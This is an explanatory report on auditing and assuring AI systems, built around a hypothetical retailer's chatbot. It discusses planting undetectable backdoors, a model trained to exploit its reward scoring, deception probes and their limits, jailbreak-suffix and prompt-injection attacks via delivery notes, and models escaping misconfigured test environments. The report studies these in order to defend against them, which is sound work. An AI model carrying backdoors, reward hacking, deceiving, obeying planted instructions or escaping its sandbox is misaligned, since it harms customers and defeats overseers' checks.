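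### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor from any realistic amount of testing. Their construction uses digital signatures, which are cryptographic codes that let a recipient verify who sent a message.

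The developer keeps a secret signing key and adds a component to the model that checks whether part of each input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the altered model gives the output the developer chose. Otherwise, it answers as the original would. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, and online banking relies on that being infeasible.

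The theorem assumes that secure signatures exist and that the tester has limited computing power and can only send inputs and observe outputs. An expert who inspects the network might notice the component that checks signatures. For some simple types of model, though, Goldwasser and colleagues hid the backdoor in the random numbers used in training, so that even someone with all the parameters and the training data couldn't efficiently detect it. That result assumes that certain other mathematical problems are hard to solve, and the proof does not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

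The result rules out a general guarantee from testing alone when the developer might be dishonest. It also counts against the claim that testing outputs is enough to establish robustness, because the construction can produce a classifier that looks robust in every feasible test even though the developer knows how to change its answer to any input by altering that input slightly. The result concerns deliberate sabotage, so it is not evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable triggers.

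### What access to the inside adds

Outsiders can have different levels of access to a model. Behavioural access lets them send inputs and read outputs, and some developers also share documents about how they built the model. White-box access adds the parameters and internal activations. Seth and Sankarapu define these terms more strictly, so that access to activations alone is "grey-box" and white-box access includes the training data and process. The retailer has only behavioural access, so it would have to rely on its supplier, or on someone the supplier gives access to, for everything described in the rest of this section.

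White-box access makes three kinds of evidence possible. A probe can detect activation patterns associated with, for example, deception, even when the output looks harmless. Researchers can also intervene to test whether a pattern affects the model's behavior. In activation patching, for example, they copy activations from a conversation in which the model refused into one in which it complied. If the model now refuses, those activations help cause refusals. Researchers can also compare the model before and after safety training. If the pattern appears only afterwards, the training probably produced it.

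*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic that tested whether access to a model's parameters and training data helps people find a hidden objective. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train it, even where users would dislike the result. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three teams had this access, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only study the model's behaviour and didn't find it.

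This is encouraging, but the successful teams had access to both the network's internals and its training data. The training data included documents that described the flaws, so a team could make considerable progress by searching them without looking inside the network. One unsuccessful team is also a very small comparison group. Seth and Sankarapu cite the exercise in support of internal evidence, but it supports access to training data at least as well.

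### A very accurate probe with mostly false alarms

The best figures that Seth and Sankarapu cite for probes come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues' *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025). In realistic scenarios where a model concealed something, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest responses in ordinary chat unrelated to deception. The rate of false alarms could be higher where honest answers touch on secrecy or bluffing.

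Suppose the retailer ran this probe on one response from each of its 2 million monthly conversations, and one response in 10,000 was deceptive:

| | Responses | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 200 | 190 to 198 |
| Honest | 1,999,800 | about 20,000 |

About 99% of the alarms would be false. If each reviewer read 12 an hour, reading them all would take ten people working full time. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

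The probe would still be useful as a first filter, because a flagged response would be about 100 times as likely to be deceptive as a random one. It would be much less useful for showing that deception is absent. The probe would flag 1% of responses if the model were never deceptive and about 1.01% if one response in 10,000 were deceptive, so the conclusion would depend on the assumed false-positive rate, as it does with a test grader when failures are rare.

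### Why a clean look inside is not enough

A probe can detect only the kinds of behavior covered by its training examples. Researchers can collect examples of lying by instructing a model to lie and recording its activations, but they can't collect examples of a hidden objective that nobody has imagined. Probes can also fail on new material. Donnelly and colleagues found that one of the probes they tested had an AUROC of 0.93 on one set of prompts but between 0.44 and 0.49 on the other three. They attribute the high score to a flaw in that set, in which the opening word of the prompt was almost enough to identify the correct answer.

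An intervention aimed at one behaviour can alter others, as the overlap between awareness and refusal in QwQ-32B illustrates. An intervention can also make a component appear to do nothing because a backup elsewhere in the network takes over.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal evidence isn't mature enough to close the gap. They propose a pilot in which an independent verifier reproduces a probe, an intervention and a before-and-after comparison inside a secure computing environment, with minimum scores fixed in advance. Requiring all three to agree makes a fluke less likely, although a developer could still train a model to produce convincing internal signals. They think parts of the pilot are feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

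The pilot also excludes the hardest claims. It covers statements of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as "the model reliably refuses detailed requests about biological weapons". A verifier can check these statements on held-out prompts. "The model has no hidden objective" doesn't have that form, so the pilot wouldn't prove it even if it succeeded completely.

Auditors could make a clean result more informative by planting hidden objectives, much as testers plant disclosures to check a grader, and measuring how often their methods find them. Suppose a team finds nine in ten planted objectives and never raises a false alarm, and an observer initially puts the chance that the retailer's model has a hidden objective at 10%. If the team finds nothing in that model, the observer's estimate should fall to about 1%. But planted objectives, like planted disclosures, may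 be easier to find than real ones. If the team would find only half of the real ones, the estimate should fall only to about 5%.

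## Guarantees from proofs and from fixed controls around the model

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, while tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. A successful proof rules out any backdoor whose trigger lies in that set, which no feasible amount of testing could do. Researchers can already prove some properties of small neural networks, but nothing close to the retailer's promise about its agent. The retailer can get a more useful guarantee from the ordinary software around the model.

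### Proving a property for every input in a region

To verify a network, someone defines a region of inputs and a set of bad outputs, and software tries to prove that no input in the region leads to a bad output. For an image classifier, the region might contain every version of a cat photo in which each pixel's brightness changes by at most 1/255 of the full range. The bad outputs would be all labels other than "cat".

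The software calculates limits on what each part of the network can produce. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If only results below 0.3 are bad, this proves that no pair of inputs in these ranges gives a bad result, without testing any of them. In a real network, the software calculates these limits layer by layer until it reaches the output.

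These limits are often too wide. If a later neuron subtracts a from itself, the result is always 0, but software that tracks only the ranges will allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. So the network may be safe even when the calculated range includes bad outputs. An exact method then splits the region into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation until it either proves every piece safe or finds a real counterexample. A conservative method may stop earlier and report that the result is unknown. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that the leading tools usually give up exactness on large networks because the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast in the worst case.

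### What exact verification can handle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 verification tools. The table shows how the overall winner did on five sets of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges of five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation | 139 proved, 47 counterexamples, none unsolved |
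| Large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 proved, none unsolved |
| Object recognition indoors | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny movements of the camera | 93 proved, 6 counterexamples, 1 unsolved |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 proved, 77 unsolved |
| Text classifier | 4,000 | Boxes around reworded sentences | 418 proved, 662 counterexamples, none unsolved |

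The aircraft network suits this method best. It has only five inputs, each with a clear meaning, and its output is advice on which way to turn, so engineers can state what it should do in terms of the aircraft's situation.

The tool solved every problem for the largest network but failed on many for the transformers, so the number of parameters isn't the only obstacle. Language models are also transformers, with billions of parameters instead of 70,000. Easy problems had been removed from the transformer set, so the tool would probably do better on ordinary images.

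Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result needs confirmation, because the designers had also removed nearly all images with counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. On other problems, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 86 such answers on the text classifier alone. An auditor who receives a proof should therefore ask whether a second tool agrees. Proofs that other software can check would be better still, and the competition's organisers eventually want tools to produce them.

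The text classifier is closest to the retailer's filters, and its results are hard to interpret. Its input is a list of 30 numbers that another model computes from a sentence. Researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted all the versions into numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. A counterexample is a point in the box that the classifier gets wrong, but there may be no sentence that produces those numbers. A proof covers the whole box, but a rewording that the researchers didn't generate may lie outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the model that converts sentences into numbers.

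### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network's internals. They add noise to an image many times and let the network vote on the noisy copies:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each. The most common label becomes the candidate answer.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get that label.
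3. Calculate p, a lower limit on the label's true share of the vote, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the radius within which the majority cannot change:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 98% of the copies get the label "cat". The lower limit p is about 97.9%, which converts to 2.03, so the radius is about 0.51.

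The radius measures the total change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker can change one pixel by half the full range, or 1,000 pixels by about 4 levels out of 255 each.

The method works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change by more than a certain amount. In the worst case, all the copies that don't get the label "cat" lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the image. Cohen and colleagues show that even then the share for "cat" stays at or above

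Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − size of the change / σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. This stays above one half as long as the change is smaller than the radius. The calculation assumes nothing about the network, so it works for a network of any size.

Within the radius, no attack can change the majority label. The 99.9% refers to the random sampling, which has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a radius that is too large. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a company that certifies the vote but deploys the original network has no guarantee. The certified label can still be wrong. If the network labels the cat a dog in nearly every noisy copy, the method will certify "dog".

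Certifying one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, took 110 seconds, so 5,000 images would take more than six days on the same hardware. Everyday use is faster because the system can vote without calculating a radius. A vote with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but was too close to give an answer for 12% of images. The noise also makes the network less accurate. With σ at 0.25, the system labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% were both labelled correctly and certified to a radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best figure was 12%.

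Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, because the lower limit on that label's share is 0.001^(1/100,000). This is the formula used for the retailer's clean run, with 0.1% in place of 5%.

### Certificates for text filters

Adding a little noise to a sentence is harder, because changing one word can reverse its meaning. SmoothLLM, a defence for language models, changes random characters in copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, since attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change. It proposes a certificate that allows a small chance that the attack still succeeds, based on data from known attacks. This is more realistic, but the guarantee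 then depends on new attacks being about as fragile as the known ones.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a firmer guarantee against one kind of attack, in which someone adds tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. The paper's method, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs the filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the method deletes up to 20 tokens and the attacker added no more than 20, one version must be the original request, so the method is certain to block the attack if the filter catches that request.

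With Llama 2 as the filter, the method had a certified detection rate of 92% on a set of harmful prompts and let through 97% of safe ones. The 92% is the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches when nobody attacks it, so there is no guarantee for the other 8%. False alarms occur because deleting part of a safe prompt can leave text that looks harmful. For example, if a customer of the retailer asks "Give me my sister's address-change form", deleting the end leaves "Give me my sister's address".

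The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can put the tokens anywhere. For a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens, the method needs 21 checks if the added tokens are all at the end, about 2,000 if they form one block somewhere in the prompt, and more than 10^20 if they can be scattered.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a form of smoothing cut the success rate of one family of attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% utility on harmless tasks. These figures come from attacks that the researchers ran. The proven guarantee covers only prompts that differ from the original in a limited number of places. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) finds that provable defences for language models often add computation and make the models less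 useful.

### Limits of the region and the property

A person who wants an address from the retailer's agent can write a new request in Welsh or pretend to be a courier, instead of adding a string to a known request. Erase-and-check gives no guarantee against this, because the original harmful request appears nowhere in the prompt. A certificate for 20 added tokens is therefore good evidence about attacks that add strings, but almost no evidence about whether the safeguard would stop an impostor who keeps trying.

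The same limitation applies to images. In the indoor recognition problems, the camera's movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera moves much further whenever the robot turns. Proofs over such small regions show that the network has no extremely sensitive spots near the tested images, but they don't show that it will recognise a chair from across the room.

A proof also needs a property written in formal terms, and "harmful" has no agreed formal definition. The retailer could try "no reply contains an address that belongs to another customer", which is precise enough for a computer to check. But this rule forbids the agent from telling a man his own address if his wife has an account at the same address, and it allows the agent to tell him that his former wife has moved in with her mother. The agent could therefore break the promise even if a valid proof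 showed that it always follows the rule.

### Undecidability

Programmers have proved many programs correct. People sometimes argue that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe because questions about what programs do are undecidable. But Rice's theorem, on which this argument rests, shows only that no single method can answer such questions for every possible program, and it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one.

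The theorem applies even less to a fixed network with a limit on the length of its input. The number of possible inputs is finite, so in principle a computer could try them all and check each answer against a formal rule. If the agent picks words at random, the computer could also try every sequence of random numbers that the software can generate. This method would not work for an agent that could run forever with unlimited memory, but the retailer can cap the length of each conversation and the number of steps.

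In practice, no computer could try all 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens. Exact verification avoids trying them one by one, but it doesn't yet work for networks as large as language models. Both methods also require someone to write the formal rule. Better tools can make size less of an obstacle, but they don't help with writing the rule.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world, not only about its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes doing this with three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification states what must or must not happen, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the retailer, the world model would have to cover customers, accounts, couriers and the database. The specification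 might be that nobody learns an address they have no right to know.

This is the right kind of claim, because shoppers care about what happens to their addresses rather than about points in a 30-dimensional box. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model assumes that each account has one user, a verifier could prove that nobody's address reaches anyone else, but the guarantee would fail for a separated couple who still share a password.

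The programme requires a model of all the future effects relevant to the specification, with cautious overestimates where feasible, but not a complete model of the world. Someone still has to know which effects are relevant, and the shared password is easy to miss. Testing the world model's predictions is of limited help. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews the literature on AI systems that use such models to plan, and concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety, since errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or carrying out an action.

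The programme seems most promising where the surroundings are simple and people already have good models of them. A customer-service agent is close to the hardest case because strangers can write whatever they like to it. The retailer can still apply the idea to a part of its system that is simple enough to describe fully, such as the link between the agent and the customer database.

### Moving the claim to a database permission

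Suppose the agent looks up orders with a search tool. In a careless design, the model fills in the customer number, so anyone who gets it to enter a different number can see another customer's record. In a better design, the retailer's server takes the number from the customer's login, and the database returns only records with that number. The model can't read or change this step, so the search returns only the logged-in customer's records, whatever an attacker gets the model to write.

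Instead of making a claim about the model, the retailer can now claim that a fixed control, the search tool, never returns a record belonging to anyone but the logged-in customer. An auditor can check this in much the same way as the refund rule. She reads the rule and confirms that the customer number comes from the login. She then sends requests straight to the search tool, including one for another customer's order, one with no customer number and one from an expired login. This is stricter than testing through the model, because she can send any request that a completely compromised model could send. She also doesn't need a grader, because she only has to check whether the tool returned a record.

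The model's own failure rate then matters much less for this database. Even if every attack on the model succeeded, it would have no other customer's records to disclose. The guarantee also holds if the supplier updates the model without notice, or if the model behaves differently when tested.

The permission makes the agent less useful. It can no longer help a woman trace her elderly father's order unless the retailer builds a way for him to authorise her. The retailer can see this drawback in advance and decide whether to accept it.

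### What the permission leaves unproved

The agent may have other sources of data. A courier may have typed a neighbour's address into the delivery note on the customer's own order, and the permission will let the agent read the note because it belongs to that order. If the retailer trained the model on old conversations, the model may have memorised addresses from them. A memory feature that carries information between conversations could leak data without accessing the database.

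Someone can also configure the permission wrongly. An engineer might add a table of returned parcels and forget to apply the rule to it, or connect a new tool through an administrator's account that can read everything. A cache might store one customer's search result and serve it to another. The rule would still be correct in all these cases, so the auditor has to check that every route to the data passes through it.

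The permission also does not prevent harm from data that the agent is allowed to retrieve. If the former husband logs in with the shared password, the database treats him as the customer. An attacker can plant instructions in a delivery note that tell the agent to e-mail the customer's order history to an outside address. The permission allows this search because every record belongs to the logged-in customer. To stop the e-mail, the retailer needs a limit on where the agent can send data.

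### Limiting where data can go

CaMeL, a design from 2025, is meant to provide such a limit. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models and ordinary software. One model sees the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads untrusted text, such as e-mails or delivery notes, but can't use any tools. The software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks written policies before every tool call.

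Suppose a customer asks the agent to e-mail her the delivery date of her parcel. The plan might be to fetch the order, have the second model extract the date from the delivery note, and send it to the address on her account. Instructions planted in the note may cause the second model to return the wrong date. But that model can't add a step to the plan, and a policy that accepts only the e-mail address on the account will block any other recipient. The design therefore limits where data can go but doesn't ensure that the data are correct.

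CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. But it treats the user's request as trustworthy, and many of the retailer's attackers are users. The retailer therefore needs both CaMeL, which can protect a customer from instructions that someone else planted, and the database permission, which can protect customers from each other.

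*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents that work together. It compares this version with agents that each run CaMeL separately and with agents that rely on their models' own resistance to attacks. Both CaMeL versions needed extra preparation to be reasonably useful. An ordinary agent can call a tool and work out how to read the result, but CaMeL's first model has to write the plan before it sees any results, so someone must describe in advance exactly what each tool returns. The paper presents this as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for an order database with fixed fields, but the retailer would have to repeat part of the job whenever a tool changed. The retailer should also measure the loss of usefulness on its own customers' requests, because they may need plans that change partway through more often than AgentDojo's tasks do.

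### Testing the fixed controls

A fixed control is easier to verify than a model, but even a correctly designed one guarantees nothing until someone has checked the configuration that is actually running. Network rules and access permissions, for example, are fixed controls used to isolate test environments. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real outside systems from misconfigured test environments that should have contained them. These failures don't show that such controls are weak in principle.

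Every hour, a program could check the retailer's database permission by logging in as one dummy customer and requesting another dummy customer's record through each tool the agent can use. If a record comes back, the program can immediately disconnect the agent from the database. The retailer should also run the check whenever an engineer adds a table or a tool, and an auditor should confirm that the list of tools is complete. As with the refund rule, a handful of tests is enough, so scheduled testing works as intended here.

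## From evidence to an auditor's opinion

By the end of June, the retailer has a permission check on its database, a run of 5,000 adversarial cases with no failures, a report from its red-teamers and several weeks of monitoring. Its business partners won't read all of this, and most couldn't judge it if they did, so they want an auditor to tell them what it shows overall. The auditor first has to work out which evidence supports which part of the retailer's promise, and which parts have no support.

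### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers of safety-critical systems write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, evidence is a record such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Companies often leave out the argument. For example, "the agent passed 5,000 cases" is evidence and "customers' data are safe" is a claim, but an argument connecting them must give a reason to think that real conversations resemble the test cases.

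The main claim is usually too broad to support directly, so the writer divides it into narrower claims and argues that together they are enough to support it. The retailer could divide its promise into one claim for each route through which data might leave. A critic can then object that the retailer has missed a route, such as a delivery note that contains a neighbour's address.

The retailer could respond by searching the delivery notes for stray addresses, stopping the agent from reading the notes, or limiting its claim to order records. If it does none of these, the permission check is still good evidence about the search tool, but the main claim is weaker because no evidence supports it for delivery notes.

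The UK AI Security Institute has published an example safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI model could help people do serious harm. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer uses that estimate to model how many would-be attackers would be deterred, and updates the result after release as new attacks appear. The model of attackers looks like the weakest part of the case, since there is little data on how long such people persist.

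### A safety case for the retailer's agent

Suppose the retailer claims that version 3.3 of its agent, used in the web chat, gives out another customer's data fewer than ten times a month. Tests of a learned model can't show that this never happens. Version 3.3 runs on a dated snapshot of the supplier's model.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Open objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search tool returns only the logged-in customer's records | A permission check, repeated every hour | The rule is a fixed control, so a few cases can represent the rest | An engineer may add a route that bypasses the rule |
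| Familiar kinds of attack rarely work | 5,000 new cases from 500 templates on 14 May, with no failures | A failure rate above about 0.17% is unlikely, which means at most about 7 of 4,000 monthly attacks | Real attackers may be better than the testers |
| Someone with a free weekend is unlikely to do better | Two red-teamers with customer accounts found nothing in 40 hours | They are at least as skilled as such a person | A criminal group has far more time and more accounts |
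| Accidental disclosures are rare | A monitor checked 3.2 million conversations, and people who read every flag confirmed no disclosure | If the monitor catches 80% of disclosures, more than two or three a month is unlikely | The monitor may miss some kinds altogether |

Each piece of evidence supports only its own row. For example, the permission check doesn't show that the agent withholds what it reads in a delivery note. All four rows also assume that customers were talking to version 3.3, which the retailer's own records have to establish.

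The main claim is true only if all four narrower claims are true. If each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. A longer safety case is therefore not necessarily stronger, because each added claim that it depends on could be wrong. Further independent evidence for an existing claim does strengthen the case.

### One blind spot in four checks

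Four clean results support each other less if they share a weakness. Suppose the retailer's model grader doesn't count hints as disclosures. When the agent tells a man that his former wife's parcels now go to her mother's house, the grader marks the answer as safe. The testers used this grader on the 5,000 cases, the red-teamers used it to decide which conversations to report, and the monitor is the same model. The permission check doesn't catch the disclosure either, because a courier had typed the information into a note on the man's own order. All four results could therefore be clean no matter how often the agent gives such hints.

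Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model from reliability engineering to describe this. Applied to k checks, it gives:

chance that all k checks miss a fault = c + (1 − c) × q^k

Here c is the chance that a shared blind spot hides the fault from every check, and q is the chance that a single check misses it for some other reason. Suppose c is 10% and q is 11%. Each check then misses about 20% of faults. If the four checks were independent, they would all miss a fault 0.16% of the time. With the shared blind spot, they all miss it 10% of the time, about 60 times as often, and using a hundred such checks would not bring that rate below 10%.

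Using a grader from another company may help less than expected. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine model graders from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent graders would. A check that works differently is more useful, such as having two people read 500 conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts, preferably ones in which the agent had read a delivery note. Human readers share no components with the agent, though people and models may still find the same cases hard.

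Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, how much the auditor's tools share with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An outside firm that the retailer pays would get a 2 on the first question, but if it used the agent's model as its grader, the audit would get a 0 overall. This rule is a useful reminder that an outside firm may not be independent in every sense. For a safety case, though, it seems better to grade each claim separately, because the permission check doesn't need a grader.

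Their paper also reports that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That number depends on values they chose for the model, such as a 90% share of common failures, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how real audits perform.

### Four proposed assurance levels

An auditor's confidence also depends on what the company let the auditor see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models.

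| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
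| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews with staff | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware |
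| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they check it against direct evidence, but assume that their samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

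These levels don't correspond neatly to limited and reasonable assurance. Accountants' levels describe the remaining risk that a conclusion about a particular claim is wrong, whereas the AALs describe how deeply auditors examined a company. An auditor with little access could give reasonable assurance on a narrow claim, such as that the retailer's search tool follows its rule, but even one with full access couldn't give the same assurance that a model has no hidden objective, because no existing method can establish that. AAL-1 is closest to limited assurance, since auditors conclude roughly that they found no glaring problem, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions wouldn't count such work as an audit.

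They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. A frontier developer can afford these prices more easily than a small business with a chatbot. Some of the authors work at organisations that test or insure AI systems, including AIUC, so they have an interest in audits becoming common.

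Brundage and colleagues also describe the abstraction error, a concept that is useful whatever the audit costs. An auditor makes this error by reaching a correct conclusion about one part of a system and treating it as a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor may correctly find that the retailer's web chat is well protected and conclude that the whole system is, even though call-centre staff use another copy of the agent that can read every customer's record.

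### Two opinions on the same evidence

Suppose an auditor has the four results in the retailer's safety case, and knows that the grader misses hints. One possible opinion is:

> In our opinion, the retailer's AI safeguards are effective, and its customer-service agent protects customers' data.

The evidence doesn't support this statement. A reader can't tell which version the auditor examined, when, or by what standard. "Effective" suggests that the safeguards will hold against any attacker, and "customers' data" includes information that could have leaked without any of the checks detecting it. The call-centre copy also counts as the retailer's customer-service agent, but nobody tested it.

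The same evidence does support this opinion:

> We examined version 3.3 of the retailer's customer-service agent, in its web chat, from 14 May to 30 June. We judged it against the retailer's disclosure policy of 1 May. In our opinion, the order-search tool returned only records belonging to the logged-in customer. We read the access rule, sent requests directly to the tool, and inspected the logs of hourly checks and of changes to the tools. We give no opinion on whether the agent disclosed other customers' data in its answers, but we report these results. On 14 May, outside testers ran 5,000 new cases from 500 templates and recorded no disclosure. Two red-teamers with ordinary customer accounts found none in 40 hours. A monitor checked 3.2 million conversations and flagged 3,200, and people who read all of those found no disclosure. The testers, the red-teamers and the monitor all relied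 on one model grader, which does not reliably recognise hints. We did not examine hints, the contents of delivery notes, the call centre or any other version. The test results may no longer hold after a change to the model, its instructions, its filters or its tools.

The second opinion separates what the auditor concludes from what she only reports. She can be confident about the search tool because she knows how it works. An auditor who trusted the grader on obvious disclosures, such as a full address, might also give limited assurance on those. She couldn't give even limited assurance on hints unless the policy defined them, because both levels of assurance need suitable criteria.

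Her statement about the 3.2 million conversations also depends on the records being complete. If the logging software stored only the first 20 turns of each conversation, the logs could be genuine and still contain no evidence about later turns. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a real case in which software that checked public web addresses stopped reading 74 of them at exactly its size limit, so it checked only the beginning of those responses. They recommend attaching three facts to each important record: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded.

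An opinion like this is harder to advertise, but a partner can act on it. A courier company that reads it will see that nobody examined delivery notes and can ask the retailer to have them checked before sharing more data.

### Independence, competence and access

The partner also has to trust that the auditor would have reported bad news. Auditors of AI systems usually have contracts with the companies they examine and depend on them for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want to be let back in, and she wonders what they avoid saying as a result.

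In a 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also asked companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. Several groups would weaken the threat of exclusion, since a company that dropped one critical evaluator would still be evaluated by the others.

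Independence can conflict with access. A company's internal auditors can see confidential material with less risk of leaks, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Gomez and colleagues suggest having an internal chief auditor who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists. For outside auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose secure rooms and monitored devices, so that a company has less reason to refuse access. If it still refuses without a good reason, they think the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding. That seems right for the retailer too. If it won't show the auditor the list of tools its agent can use, she shouldn't assume the list is complete.

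Competence is a separate problem, because few people understand both audits and language models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that technical evaluators know about model behaviour and attacks, while auditors know about controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. An auditor could follow every procedure and still not notice that 5,000 test cases came from 50 templates. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that even specialists struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to.

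### Allegations about a SOC 2 vendor

A dispute in 2026 shows why readers worry about audit quality even for ordinary controls. Delve is a start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents. In March, an anonymous writer called deepdelver alleged in *Delve* that the company gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened. The writer also alleged that all its clients received identical reports, which falsely claimed independent verification. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company is also accused of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports.

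Delve disputes these allegations. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company says the reports resemble each other because they use standard industry templates. In May, Mondaq's legal commentary, also titled *The Delve Scandal*, still described the dispute as unresolved.

The AICPA has announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. Its notice does not name the vendor or contain any findings. The AICPA says it will act against its members if it finds that auditors broke professional standards, lacked a licence or were not enrolled in peer review, the system in which accounting firms check each other's work.

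Accountants had identified the risk before the allegations appeared. In February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned that auditors' independence could be questioned if they accept unrealistic deadlines, or clients from a platform that promises those clients favourable results. In April, AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) gave guidance to auditors who have business arrangements with makers of compliance software. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains that the ethics staff are concerned about auditors who also audit the software maker's customers.

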